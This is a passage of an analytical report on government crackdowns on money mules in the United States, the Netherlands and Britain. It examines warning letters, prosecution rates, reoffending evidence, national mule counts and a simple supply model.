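Some of the people charged did more than move money. In a Missouri case from the 2024 campaign, the US Department of Justice alleged that one man recruited college students to collect victims' money and open bank accounts, while two others gave the students instructions and paid them. The three deposited about $7 million in cashier's checks into a single account. Prosecutors' count for the 2021 campaign included a man who had posed as a Social Security agent. An ordinary mule's chance of being charged during a campaign was therefore even lower than the table suggests. But each campaign lasted only about two or three months, and prosecutors also charge mules during the rest of the year.

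The campaigns also relied less on interviews as they grew. In 2019 agents interviewed more than 550 people, nearly as many as the number of mules they acted against. In 2020 they conducted just over 450 interviews and served about 2,000 letters, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against Approximately 2,300 Money Mules*, so at least 1,500 people must have received a letter without an interview. The department published no interview totals for the later campaigns.

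This could matter as much as the fall in the share charged. Scammers often impersonate federal agencies, so a cautious person might mistake an unexpected FBI letter for a scam. A romance scammer can also tell the victim to ignore it. Without an interview or a signature, prosecutors may find it harder to prove that the recipient read and understood the warning.

### Whether the threat of prosecution is credible

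The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said in 2019 that the campaign sent mules the message that "they will be caught and prosecuted". Prosecutors charged about one in 20 mules that year. In 2020 Wray credited the effort with hundreds of arrests worldwide. Most of those arrests were probably among the 422 that Europe's campaign reported, since US prosecutors charged only about 35 people.

The letter warns recipients only that they may face prosecution if they continue, so its credibility depends on the share of those who continue who are then charged. The department has not published that figure. Suppose that agencies send 4,000 letters and 20 recipients continue. If prosecutors charge all 20, the threat is highly credible even though they have charged only 0.5 per cent of the people warned. If 400 continue and prosecutors still charge 20, a mule who ignores the letter has a 95 per cent chance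 of avoiding charges, yet the totals in the table would be the same.

The few cases the department has described don't suggest that people who continue after a warning are likely to be prosecuted. When it announced the 2023 results, it named three defendants who had allegedly continued after warnings from law enforcement: Lieu and two people in Nebraska who received cashier's checks for a lottery fraud. These were examples, so there may have been more. But agencies had served about 7,200 warning letters in the campaigns from 2019 to 2021, and if even one in ten recipients had continued, prosecutors would have needed to charge hundreds of them to make prosecution likely.

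The delay also weakens the threat of prosecution. Lieu allegedly moved victims' money for nearly two years after signing the letter, and almost two more years passed before the indictment. A charge that could take four years may not do much to deter a mule who thinks mainly about next week's commission.

A low risk of prosecution matters less for unwitting mules, who may stop once they learn what the transfers are for, than for people who already suspect the truth and are weighing the money against the risk. If nearly all the additional letters after 2019 went to unwitting mules, the campaign could have grown to several times its size without needing many more prosecutions. But the department never said how many recipients it believed had been fooled, so it is impossible to tell whether the extra letters relied mainly on informing recipients or on frightening them.

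Officials were not always clear about what an "action" had achieved either. When the department announced action against 4,750 mules in 2021, Brian Turner, a senior FBI official, said the campaign had "successfully halted the activity of hundreds of money mules worldwide". Turner may have been speaking loosely, but the difference between "hundreds" and 4,750 is a reason not to assume that every mule counted in the totals stopped. The department's broader claim that the campaigns reduced fraud needs separate evidence.

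### An accountant with 80 bank accounts

Craig Clayton of Rhode Island was one of the clearest examples of a knowing mule in these campaigns. He ran an accounting business, Rochart Consulting, that offered to manage companies' finances as a "virtual CFO". According to the Justice Department's *Rhode Island Man Arrested and Charged with Laundering More than $35 Million*, he opened about 80 bank accounts in the names of 65 shell companies and charged clients a fee for moving the proceeds of internet fraud through them. He was charged with laundering more than $35 million, an average of about $440,000 per account.

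Clayton would have learned nothing new from a warning letter. He wrote to a business associate that they were "money mules complicit in" their clients' offences. He told an undercover agent posing as a possible client that some clients were fugitives. He also looked for "dirt" on a victim who had reported the fraud, hoping to distract the police. When banks and investigators asked about the shell companies, he said they were legitimate businesses.

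Federal agents arrested Clayton in February 2023 and seized a Mercedes and accounts holding several hundred thousand dollars. He pleaded guilty in May 2025 to conspiracy to launder money and obstruction of justice. The Justice Department's *Rhode Island Business Owner Sentenced to Four Years in Prison* reports that a judge sentenced him that September, at 75, to four years in prison and ordered him to pay $40,000 in restitution. The restitution is about 0.1 per cent of the money he laundered, and the Missouri woman who received probation has to repay almost 50 times as much as he does.

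Stopping one person with 80 accounts may reduce the supply of accounts available to criminals as much as stopping dozens of ordinary mules. This is a good argument for concentrating prosecutions on professionals and sending letters to everyone else. But Clayton's case took a long time. Prosecutors first alleged that he was still laundering money when agents arrested him, but after his guilty plea they said the scheme ran from 2019 to 2021. If the revised dates are right, his clients had stopped using his accounts or switched to others more than a year before the arrest.

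Other professionals sell access to different parts of the payment system. In North Carolina, prosecutors charged a man who had allegedly agreed to obtain card-processing or similar payment services in his own name for a fraudulent tech support business, in return for 3 per cent of the revenue. Many individual mules receive a larger cut, but he could earn his on every payment the business took, and the fraudsters would not need to find a new mule each time.

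### After the sixth campaign

The Justice Department does not seem to have announced a campaign in 2025 or 2026. Its annual reports to Congress on elder fraud are further evidence that the Initiative lapsed. The 2024 report has a passage on the "Sixth Money Mule Initiative". The 59-page main text of the next one, the *Annual Report to Congress on Department of Justice Activities* (2025), mentions neither the Initiative nor money mules. That report covers July 2024 to June 2025, which includes the spring when a seventh campaign would have been due.

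The initiative continued after an earlier gap of about 17 months between its announcements of December 2021 and May 2023. By December 2026, the current gap had lasted 31 months. The Justice Department's *World Elder Abuse Awareness Day (WEAAD) 2026* (2026), part of its outreach on elder fraud that June, promoted a campaign about scammers who impersonate government officials.

The loss of the Initiative's coordinator may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. The department planned to disband the Consumer Protection Branch by 30 September 2025, moving its criminal work to the Criminal Division and keeping civil enforcement in the Civil Division. That split would have made it harder to run a programme that combined letters, civil orders and prosecutions, but a spring 2025 campaign would have finished about four months before the deadline. The branch may have dropped a project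 that depended on half a dozen other agencies because it expected to close, or the department's priorities may have changed earlier.

It is unclear who, if anyone, took over the campaign. The Civil Division's Commercial Litigation Branch issued the 2025 elder-fraud report but did not assign the mule work to anyone in it. The FBI and the Postal Inspection Service can still warn mules without a national campaign. Lieu's letter, for example, dates from May 2019, between the first and second campaigns.

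The annual surge of warning letters seems to have lapsed, but prosecutors still charge people who do a mule's work. In February 2025 Moinuddin Mohammed, a courier in a government impersonation scam, was sentenced to 97 months in prison. Kishan Patel, another courier in the same scheme, was sentenced to 63 months that June. Their cases and that of a third courier led investigators to Bhavesh Kumar Thakkar, who allegedly coordinated couriers across the country and whom the Justice Department linked to losses of at least $150 million. The report gives the same reason for pursuing couriers that officials had given for the Initiative, which is that fraudsters abroad cannot collect victims' money without people in the United States.

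The FBI did expand another programme of warnings, for victims. Since January 2024, in Operation Level Up, agents have looked for people who are losing money to fake cryptocurrency investments and told them about the fraud. By June 2025 they had notified 6,475 people, of whom 77 per cent had not realised that they were being scammed. The FBI estimated that the warnings had saved victims about $401 million, a figure that depends on how much more they would otherwise have lost. The FBI at least recorded whether the people it warned already knew about the scam. The agencies never reported the equivalent for the more than 14,000 letters they sent to mules.

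## What mules did after a warning or an arrest

Some mules carried on after a warning, according to an FBI official. James Barnacle, then head of the bureau's money laundering unit, told a financial crime conference in Las Vegas in September 2019 that 15 per cent of the people agents had interviewed were "still doing mule activity". Bethencourt (2019) reported the remark for the trade news site moneylaundering.com. The FBI itself does not seem to have published the figure or updated it since.

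### Where the 15 per cent came from

The FBI searched for the term "money mule" in the suspicious activity reports that US financial institutions had filed in the three months to 1 October 2018, and found about 6,000 suspects. It then kept only those whom at least five institutions had flagged. These people each held several accounts and had moved $1.7 million on average.

Agents visited about 300 suspected mules and asked each up to 40 questions about how they had become involved, whether they knew the transfers were illegal and who ended up with the money.

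Fifteen per cent of 300 is about 45 people. Barnacle said agents would return to them that year with "some bracelets" and take them to jail. Prosecutors charged just over 30 people in the campaign that followed, and the Justice Department did not say how many had ignored an earlier warning. Even if all of them had, some of the 45 were not charged that autumn.

### Which way the figure errs

Barnacle did not explain how the FBI knew who was still active. The most likely source is new reports from banks. If so, the FBI would have counted mules as having stopped when no bank noticed their transfers, and the true share who continued was probably above 15 per cent. If banks noticed only half of those who continued, it was 30 per cent. The count would also have missed anyone who began using a relative's account or switched to cash. Banks may also report harmless payments by customers they already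 distrust, which would inflate the count, but probably by less.

The follow-up was also short. Agents chose their targets from reports filed up to October 2018, so Barnacle was speaking less than a year after the visits. Some people who had paused may have started again later, which is another reason 15 per cent may be too low.

For mules in general, though, the figure may be too high. Someone whom five institutions have flagged has probably lost accounts before and opened new ones. A person who forwarded a single payment for an online fiancé should be easier to stop. But agents questioned these 300 people at their doors, whereas many people in later campaigns apparently received only a letter, which is easier to ignore. It is hard to say which difference matters more. If 15 per cent of the more than 14,000 people who received letters from 2019 to 2024 had carried on, that would be about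 2,100 people, 14 times as many as prosecutors charged in all six campaigns.

The share who continued is the same with or without a comparison group, but without one it is unclear how many of the others stopped because of the visits. The FBI picked these people when they were busy, just after several banks had reported them. Many would have been less active a year later whatever the FBI did, because banks had closed their accounts or a recruiter had moved on. Barnacle's figure is consistent with the visits persuading only 5 per cent of people to stop, if 80 per cent would have stopped anyway, or 55 per cent, if 30 per cent would have.

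Chance is a smaller problem, because with 300 people the margin of error is about four percentage points. The 15 per cent is best treated as the minimum share of these heavy movers who continued. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary mules, and almost no evidence about the effect of the warning itself.

### The claim that the "vast majority" stop

The COPS Office, the part of the Justice Department that supports local police, claimed more broadly in an early 2021 article that the "vast majority" of people who receive a warning letter stop moving money for fraudsters. It gave no number, cited no study and did not say how long anyone had tracked the recipients. The office wrote the article to encourage local officers to interview mules and serve letters when they lacked the capacity for a full investigation.

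The claim may rest on Barnacle's figure of 85 per cent, which could be described as a vast majority, or on the impressions of the agents involved. The COPS Office also advised officers to document each warning and, if possible, set up an alert in case the person continued. If federal agencies followed the same advice, they may already have most of the data needed to test the claim.

A warning could plausibly stop unwitting mules, who lose their reason for helping once they understand what the money is. In SecurityWeek's December 2018 news story *FBI Steps Up Efforts Against ‘Money Mules’ Online Fraud*, Steven D'Antuono, an FBI section chief for financial crimes, said that when agents explained what the transfers were for, "a lot of times, the horror is there". But agents saw this reaction during the interview, so it doesn't show whether the mules stopped moving money afterwards, and complicit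 mules had good reason to fake it.

Press coverage made the results sound more certain than the Justice Department had. In December 2019 the department said that agencies had taken action "to halt the conduct" of more than 600 mules, which described the aim but didn't establish that the mules had stopped. Threatpost's *Feds Crack Down on Money Mules, Warn of BEC Scams* reported that more than 600 had been halted, compared with 400 "stopped last year". Those 400 probably included the people Barnacle's agents had visited, and Barnacle had said in September that about 45 of the people visited were still acting as mules.

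### People who carried on

Serena Lieu, the Californian who signed an FBI letter in May 2019, resembles the people in Barnacle's group. According to the Justice Department, she had opened 11 accounts at seven institutions since 2017. She allegedly received $1.8 million after signing, about 17 times the payment that first drew the agents' attention. Prosecutors say she moved more than $560,000 to other banks and to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. An FBI letter does not close accounts, so a mule who ignores it can keep moving money until a bank intervenes.

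Lieu faced three counts of money laundering and three of making transactions with criminal proceeds. The court released her on a $50,000 bond and set a trial date in April 2023. The Justice Department does not seem to have announced a verdict, guilty plea or sentence since then, so the best-known case of a mule ignoring a warning remains unproven.

The two Nebraska defendants the department mentioned alongside Lieu were probably Kenneth and Elaine Breyer, a couple in their seventies from Gretna. The Justice Department's *Gretna Couple Sentenced for Conducting an Unlicensed Money Transmitting Business* (2024) matches the earlier description, although it does not mention a warning. A fraudster had told an elderly woman in Kentucky that she had won $18.5 million but must first pay taxes and fees. Over ten days in February 2023, she mailed $70,000 to the Breyers, who sent on $55,000 before investigators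 seized the rest. A judge sentenced them to five years of probation and ordered them to repay the $55,000. Prosecutors can prove unlicensed money transmission without showing that a defendant knew the money was stolen, so the conviction does not show whether the couple understood what they were doing.

A woman named Reeves, from Kennett, Missouri, kept helping with bank fraud after the FBI warned her. She pleaded guilty and, according to the Justice Department, was sentenced to 15 months in prison and ordered to repay $565,000 to Bank of America.

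Sharon Dolisi, the 79-year-old whom a judge ordered to repay $1.97 million, kept going for much longer. A bank closed her account less than a week after her first deposit in April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Missouri Woman Sentenced to 3 Years of Probation*, but she used other accounts. In October 2024 she falsely told law enforcement that she was not receiving money from anyone or sending it on. Four days later she told a bank that the $64,500 she had withdrawn in cash was for trading gold. She kept depositing victims' cheques until June 2025, more than two years after the first bank closed her account. She had also supplied debit cards to accomplices in Jamaica, who could withdraw the money themselves.

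These cases show that a closed account or a visit from investigators does not stop every mule. They cannot show how common it is to carry on, because prosecutors do not issue press releases about people who stopped. The penalties were also uneven. Reeves went to prison, while Dolisi, who moved more than three times as much money, received probation, perhaps because of her age.

### No reoffending rate for arrested mules

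All of these people continued after a warning or questioning, but nobody seems to have published how often mules in the United States or Europe return after an arrest or a conviction.

EMMA had the best opportunity to measure reoffending, because it ran nine times in eight years and many of the same countries took part repeatedly. DutchNews.nl's *200 questioned in Dutch-led crackdown on ‘money mules’* (2016) covered only interviews and arrests in the first edition, and none of the later announcements gave the number of mules police had already caught in an earlier edition. Europol and its partners do not appear to have published reoffending data elsewhere.

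Dutch reoffending rates offer a rough comparison. *Factsheet Recidive en Effectiviteit* (2022), from the Netherlands' national institute for crime research (NSCR), gives rates of 28 per cent for adults after community service, 47 per cent for adults after detention, and 35 per cent overall for offenders under 18. Barnacle's 15 per cent is lower, but the Dutch rates cover convicted offenders of every kind, whereas the FBI was looking for one activity among people it had mostly only warned. The Dutch rates also don't show that community service works better than prison, since judges tend to send people with worse records to prison.

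Dutch researchers have studied young mules closely, but mainly to learn how they get involved. Luuk Bekkers, a criminologist, surveyed more than 3,000 young people, analysed recruitment messages on Instagram, ran an online experiment and reviewed 15 completed police investigations. The summary of the resulting thesis, *How youth become money mules* (VU Amsterdam, 2025), does not indicate that Bekkers followed mules after police caught them. Leukfeldt and Kleemans analysed 112 statements by mules, but these came from criminal investigations and do not cover what the mules did afterwards.

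Dutch authorities have also tried out programmes for mules. *Naar een interventie tegen geldezels*, a study for a pilot in Haarlem, describes trials by the probation service and by Halt, which offers young offenders an alternative to prosecution. Some young mules were trained to resist pressure, and others had to give talks in schools. Even so, according to the study, it was unclear whether or how anyone could prevent people from lending out their accounts.

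A 2006 study of Halt shows why a comparison group matters. Researchers compared young people who went through Halt with others whom the authorities had excused from it. After a year, the two groups had committed offences equally often and of equal seriousness, according to DSP-groep's *Samenvatting Halt Vernieuwd*. Among the Halt participants, only those with hardly any problems to begin with did slightly better. Without the second group, everyone who stayed out of trouble would have looked like a success for Halt. Few if any of these young people were mules, and Halt has changed since. WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, is now running a new study of its effects.

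The first direct evidence on mules may come from a new round of Dutch pilots. The earlier pilots, in Almere, Enschede, Leeuwarden and Vlaardingen, finished at the end of 2025. They were for mules aged 8 to 27 and had separate approaches for first offenders and for people with several offences. Evaluators are looking only at how those pilots ran. The new pilots were due to start in April 2026 and finish in summer 2027, and the government has promised to measure their effect, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Bestrijding georganiseerde criminaliteit* (2026), a letter from the justice minister to parliament.

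The new pilots offer vulnerable young mules a way out, with one person coordinating help with debts, bank accounts and whatever led them into muling. People who deliberately lent out an account for profit do not qualify if prosecution is more appropriate. This exclusion is sensible, but because it leaves out the most determined mules, participants will probably reoffend less than other mules even if the help does nothing. A fair test would compare them with equally vulnerable mules in cities without a pilot.

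British evidence is more limited. Cardiff University's *Nearly half of money laundering offences in England and Wales involve people* describes a count of arrests and charges by age, which cannot show whether the same people offended again. In the Home Office study, Jeffreson and colleagues asked nine people how they had stopped muling, but excluded anyone who was still muling or facing prosecution.

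Police officers told Jeffreson and colleagues that "cease and desist" notices worked well for people with limited involvement. The officers also believed that people stop muling only when an agency intervenes, but some interviewees had stopped on their own, for instance when they lost trust in the recruiter. Officers who believe this will tend to credit the notice whenever someone stops. The researchers recommended evaluating interventions by banks and police, which suggests that they knew of no good evaluation.

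Britain has records that could support a study of whether suspected mules do it again. Banks and other firms filed 17,286 suspected mule cases with a shared fraud database in the first half of 2023, according to Cifas (2023), which runs it. Researchers could count how many of those people appeared again. They would have to allow for the difficulty of opening an account with a fraud marker, which would keep some people from reappearing even if they were still willing to act as mules.

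### How most mules can stop while supply holds up

Even if the "vast majority" of warned mules stop, criminals may have as many accounts to use as before. Jeffreson and colleagues found that muling typically lasts less than a month, so recruiters have to keep replacing most of their mules with or without a crackdown.

Suppose recruiters keep 1,000 mules active and each lasts a month, so they already need 1,000 new people every month. If police warn 100 of the mules and 85 stop at once, recruiters need at most 85 more people that month, and probably fewer, because most of the 85 would have left within weeks anyway. Warnings that stop 85 per cent of the mules who receive them would therefore increase the number of people recruiters need by at most 8.5 per cent, for one month.

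They can do that extra work only if enough people are willing to help or easy to fool. In *Money Mules and Cybercrime Involvement Mechanisms*, a survey of more than 3,000 Dutch people aged 16 to 25, almost 10 per cent said that recruiters had approached them. Most may have refused, but recruiters clearly have no trouble finding young people to ask. A warning letter does not deter the next candidate, who has not received one and may never hear of anyone who has. Bekkers argues for awareness campaigns partly because they might convince young people who have never lent out an account that they would be caught if they did.

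Stopping a mule like Dolisi, who lasted for more than two years, should disrupt a criminal group far more than stopping someone who was about to quit. If the 300 people the FBI visited were typical of those left after the five-institution filter, they had moved about $510 million between them. If 85 per cent of them really stopped, and would otherwise have continued at the same pace, thieves had to find another route for more than $400 million. The later campaigns reached many more people, but the agencies did not publish how much money those mules had moved.

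## Whether the supply of mules shrank in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States

There is no good evidence that the supply of mules fell after the sweeps in any of these three countries. One British count fell between 2022 and 2024, but a broader one rose by 23 per cent in 2024. The Dutch government does not know how many mules there are, although the Netherlands led EMMA.

Because nobody can count mule supply directly, the available figures count something related, such as the customers banks remove or the money victims lose.

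### Two British counts that disagree

Britain has the most useful records, including the suspected mule cases that firms report to Cifas's National Fraud Database. The UK government reported that banks identified more than 39,000 accounts with signs of muling in 2022. FF News reported a Cifas estimate of 37,000 for 2023, and Robertson's *Money mules as a service* gives a total of more than 34,000 for 2024.

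The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, has a much larger count that moved in the opposite direction. O'Donoghue (2025), in *UK’s FCA watchdog highlights sharp rise in ‘money mules’*, reported that more than 225,000 people acted as mules in 2024, up 23 per cent, so the 2023 figure must have been about 183,000. The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) has a third series, which covers customers whom firms removed for any financial crime reason and so includes many people who were not mules.

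| Year | Suspected mules (Cifas) | Mules (FCA) | Customers removed for any financial crime reason (FCA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over 39,000 | – | 317,290 (2022/23) |
| 2023 | 37,000 | about 183,000 | 408,218 (2023/24) |
| 2024 | over 34,000 | over 225,000 | 453,230 (2024/25) |
| 2025 | over 22,000, in a new category | – | – |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | over 13,000 | – | – |

The third series is the only one that goes back to EMMA's first year. Firms removed 45,091 customers in 2016/17 and ten times as many in 2024/25. Removals fell by almost 8 per cent in 2022/23, after the record sweep of autumn 2021, but rose by 29 per cent the following year. EMMA ran in both 2022 and 2023, so the sweeps do not explain why removals fell and then rose.

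The fall in Cifas's count is weaker evidence of a shrinking supply because firms did not report most of the mules they found. The FCA's *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025) found that 25 firms removed 194,084 mules between January 2022 and September 2023 but reported only 37 per cent of them, or about 72,000. The share reported ranged from 6 per cent at one firm to more than 66 per cent at others.

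Part of the gap is deliberate. To file a case, a firm needs evidence that the customer knew the money was, or might be, criminal, so the database should leave out unwitting mules. Some firms also had policies against filing cases that involved certain age groups, small losses or mules who received the money from another mule. The FCA examined a sample of unfiled cases and disagreed with the decision not to file in nearly a third.

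Small changes in these policies could account for the whole decline. If the number of mules had stayed the same but the share that firms reported had dropped from 37 to 32 per cent, Cifas's count would have fallen by about as much as it did between 2022 and 2024.

Rolfe reports in *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* that filings fell by another 17 per cent in the first half of 2025, mainly because firms reported fewer people under 30. Analysts attributed this to guidance encouraging firms to treat vulnerable customers more carefully. Fewer young people may also have become mules, but the FCA's count cannot confirm this because it does not include ages.

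Figures from Lloyds Bank alone also suggest that Cifas's count is far too low. *‘Money mule’ cases jump as young account holders targeted* (Browning, 2024) reports that Lloyds found more than 160,000 mule accounts in six years. That is about 27,000 a year, or nearly three-quarters of Cifas's estimate for the whole country in 2023. Lloyds also reported a 44 per cent rise in the year to July 2024, which included most of EMMA 9 and the months after it.

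### The apparent jump in 2026

Cifas recorded more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, two years after the last announced EMMA edition. That was 69 per cent more than in the first half of 2025, according to its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributed part of the increase to better detection and to a new filing category for mules that Cifas had introduced in 2025.

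The timing supports this explanation. A 69 per cent rise to 13,000 implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000 for the whole year, which leaves about 14,300 for the second half. If all three figures count the same thing, cases jumped in mid-2025 and then fell slightly.

The old way of counting gives about 14,000 cases for early 2025 (half of the 2024 total, less 17 per cent), almost twice the 7,700 implied by the new figures. Firms may still have been switching to the new category at the time. If so, the real number of filings could have stayed near 14,000 every six months from early 2025 to mid-2026.

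People under 30 made up 57 per cent of the cases in the first half of 2026, and people under 21 made up 17 per cent. A 20-year-old mule in 2026 was about ten when EMMA began. Even if the early publicity had persuaded every student who saw it, recruiters would now be approaching people who were too young to pay attention to it.

### No yearly count in the Netherlands

The Dutch justice minister told parliament in December 2024 that nobody had precise figures on how many young people act as mules. The written answer, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Mutluer* (2024), estimated that criminals use 0.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 25 as mules. The estimate comes from a survey of about 3,000 people, so it depends on the answers of roughly 24 of them.

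In August 2024, the Dutch Banking Association asked 258 people aged 18 to 25 whether anyone had tried to recruit them as mules. Almost one in ten said yes, about the same share as in the larger survey published in 2023. Recruiters do not seem to have become less active, but the comparison is rough. The smaller survey has a margin of error of almost four percentage points, and respondents may have been describing approaches from years earlier.

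Dutch banks permanently removed 5,267 customers over fraud in 2023. Most were probably mules, although the banks could not always tell whether a customer had taken part or had lost control of the account. About two-thirds were 25 or older, while much of the Dutch research and prevention work focuses on young people. The banks compiled the figure after the finance minister asked for better records. It covers only one year and excludes temporary blocks.

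The FCA's British count for the same year is about 35 times the Dutch count, although Britain has only about four times as many people. The two countries must be counting different things, so their totals cannot show which has more mules.

Dutch conviction figures cover a longer period, but only for young people. Courts convicted 15 people aged 18 to 22 in mule cases in 2019, 25 in 2020, 85 in 2021 and 110 in both 2022 and 2023. The rise shows that prosecutors won more cases, but it is weak evidence about the number of mules. Fewer than five people aged 22 or under were convicted in more than one such case over the five years. This is the closest figure to an official count of mules who reoffended, but it misses those who were not caught again, and people convicted in 2023 had hardly any time to reoffend.

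Mules do not become scarce just because they are easy to catch. The Dutch minister said that once police open an investigation, they have an almost 100 per cent chance of finding a mule who received the money in a bank account. The people behind the mule are much harder to find. The mule usually doesn't know who they are, and they make no effort to protect the mule. The authorities do not keep separate figures on recruiters, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dral* (2024).

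### Dutch fraud after the sweeps

Fraud figures indirectly reflect mule supply, because money stolen by bank transfer needs an account to receive it. In bank helpdesk fraud, a caller posing as a bank employee persuades the victim to move savings to a "safe" account. Dutch police recorded a few dozen cases in 2019, 7,458 in 2022 and 6,970 in 2023, according to Menterwolde.info's *Minder gevallen van en schade door bankhelpdeskfraude*. Banks counted about 6,900 victims in 2024 and 5,900 in 2025.

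This is the most promising fall in any of the series. It began after the eighth EMMA edition, but it continued for two years after the last announced one. MOB's *Rapportage 2025* (2026), from a Dutch forum on payments that includes banks and consumer groups, credits several measures for the decline. Over the same period, banks set daily limits on online transfers and made customers wait four hours before a higher limit took effect. They also worked with telephone companies to stop callers from faking a bank's number.

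Losses from helpdesk fraud rose from €22.7 million in 2024 to €25.8 million in 2025 even though the number of victims fell, because the average victim lost €4,400 instead of €3,300. The thieves needed accounts that could receive more money, though perhaps in fewer payments.

Other transfer fraud grew quickly. The Dutch central bank's *More fraud in payments in 2025* (2026) reports that fraudulent European bank transfers rose by 55 per cent to 129,000 in 2025, and their value rose from about €121 million to €148 million. These figures cover roughly two-thirds of the market and include payments that banks later reversed or refunded. If mules had become scarce, thieves would probably have struggled to receive so many more transfers.

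The public also reported more fraud. Fraudehelpdesk's *Terugblik 2025* (2026), the annual review of a Dutch advice line for fraud victims, recorded 101,734 reports, up 60 per cent, and losses of €68.5 million, up 30 per cent. Reports may have risen because more people had heard of the advice line, but that would not explain the central bank's figures, which come from payment firms.

Fraud increased in 2025, after the EMMA sweeps had stopped, but the lapse cannot explain most of the rise of more than a quarter in fraudulent card payments. Thieves can often use a stolen card to buy things directly, without sending money through a mule's account. The central bank pointed to phishing and, for transfers, to instant payments that are hard to reverse.

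### Better detection, more fraud and new bank rules

A rising count of mules is just as ambiguous. Suppose banks used to find 50 of every 100 mules and now find about 62. Their count would rise by 23 per cent, the increase the FCA reported for 2024, even if the number of mules had not changed. Some British firms use software that traces stolen money from one account to the next, so an improvement of this size is possible.

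Britain makes the receiving bank share the cost of refunds, which gives banks another reason to look for mules. The rule took effect in October 2024, according to the consumer group Which?, so it can explain only part of that year's rise, although banks knew it was coming and could have started looking earlier.

The amount of fraud also affects the number of mules, since more stolen money means more work for them. British losses from bank transfer scams rose by 19 per cent in 2025 to £576.4 million. The number of mules could therefore have risen even if the sweeps kept it lower than it would otherwise have been. That is a fair defence of the sweeps, but testing it would require an estimate of how many mules there would have been without them, and nobody seems to have produced one.

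Mules may also have moved to firms that were less likely to catch them. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025) traced £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds over eight weeks in summer 2024. Digital banks and other newer payment firms received a disproportionate share of the transfers, and one firm received 20 per cent of the traced money sent through Britain's main instant-payment system. Westmore and Owen warned that criminals might switch to other ways of moving money as banks tightened their controls. Lloyds paid for the study, which used no other bank's data, but the results are a reason not to treat a fall in mules at one bank as a fall in the overall supply.

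About 60 per cent of the mule accounts at Lloyds were more than a year old, and 20 per cent were more than five years old. Stricter checks on new customers cannot stop someone who opened an account honestly from lending it out years later, so recruiters can look for mules among almost everyone who already has one.

RUSI's *Surge in ‘money mules’ raises concern at UK financial watchdog* (2025) reports that Westmore also saw signs in August 2025 that the number of mules was growing. This is an expert's impression, though the FCA's figures support it.

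The sweeps may have been too small to affect national figures much. Even if every mule in EMMA 9 had stopped for good, most of these series would hardly have changed. The FCA's count for Britain alone in 2023 was about 17 times EMMA 9's total for 26 countries. FF News also reported that 257 financial institutions in 21 countries, all using one company's products, found nearly 2 million mule accounts in 2024.

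### Whether the US campaigns reduced fraud

When the US Justice Department announced the results of its 2023 campaign, it said investigations had shown that disrupting mule networks made it harder for fraudsters to receive money, "thereby reducing fraud victimization". It did not name the investigations or give any figures. Vanita Gupta, then the associate attorney general, said the department's efforts had "stymied fraudsters".

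An investigation could support the first part of that claim. If agents freeze an account and then find messages in which a fraudster complains about a lost payment, they have good evidence that the freeze hurt the fraudster. It is harder to show that fewer people became victims. By the time a fraudster needs a mule, the victim usually believes the story already, and the fraudster can send the victim details of a different account. Losing a mule may therefore reduce what fraudsters receive without reducing the number of people they deceive.

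Suspicious activity reports could provide the best American measure of mule supply, and the FBI could repeat its 2018 search of them every year. But the campaigns would affect the count. Luis Quesada, an FBI assistant director, said the 2023 campaign was partly meant to give banks feedback. Banks that learn more about mules will probably report more of them, so a successful campaign could make the count rise.

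The losses that victims report to the FBI have risen since the first campaign. This counts against the department's claim but does not disprove it, because losses might have risen even faster without the letters. Reported losses also depend on how many people report fraud and on how victims pay.

For example, the Justice Department's 2025 report on elder fraud gives FBI figures for 2024, the year of the sixth campaign. Older Americans lost about $1.8 billion to investment fraud, $982 million to tech support scams and $389 million to romance scams. Across all types of fraud, $2.8 billion of their losses involved cryptocurrency. A thief who receives cryptocurrency directly from a victim does not need a mule, so these losses could grow even while bank mules became scarcer.

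National losses are also so large that a modest success would not show up in them. Suppose the 2023 campaign stopped all of the roughly 4,000 mules it reached, and each would otherwise have moved another $10,000. Fraudsters would have had to forgo $40 million or receive it another way. That is about 1 per cent of what older Americans lost in 2024 to the six costliest types of fraud, so normal yearly variation could hide it.

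A better test would randomize the order in which agencies send the letters. They cannot deliver 4,000 at once, so they could choose at random which mule networks to warn in the first month and which in the third, and compare how much money victims sent to each group in between. Investigators would have to follow the recruiters, because counting only payments into the warned mules' accounts would miss payments to the mules who replace them. The agencies could leave out cases where waiting would put a known victim's savings at risk.

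The department could also have compared reports from before, during and after each campaign, especially as it ran none in 2022. That would have been weaker evidence, because fraudsters' methods and the price of cryptocurrency changed over the same period, but still more informative than an unnamed set of investigations.

### A simple model of mule supply

An illustrative model shows why removing thousands of mules may do little to the supply. The numbers are invented. Suppose that 100,000 people become mules each year and that the exit rate is 2 a year, which means that the average mule stops after six months. When the number of mules is stable, as many people enter each year as leave:

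entries = (exit rate × stock) + removals

The stock is the number of mules active at any time. Rearranging the equation gives:

stock = (entries − removals) ÷ exit rate

Without removals, the stock is 100,000 ÷ 2, or 50,000. If police and banks remove 10,000 mules a year and nobody replaces them, the stock falls to 90,000 ÷ 2, or 45,000. If recruiters find 10,000 extra people a year, the stock returns to 50,000, and the authorities have to keep removing 10,000 mules a year without reducing the supply.

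The result changes if news of the removals also discourages people from becoming mules:

| What happens | Entries per year | Removals per year | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crackdown | 100,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Removals, no replacement | 100,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| Removals, full replacement | 110,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Removals deter 5% of entrants, no replacement | 95,000 | 10,000 | 42,500 |
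| Removals deter 10% of entrants, no replacement | 90,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Removals deter 10% of entrants, recruiters replace those removed | 100,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 |

In this model, deterring one in ten potential mules reduces the stock by as much as catching 10,000. Deterrence helps even when recruiters replace everyone the authorities remove. Recruiters could cancel the effect by finding another 10,000 people, but they would have to persuade people who now think the risk is higher, and might have to pay them more.

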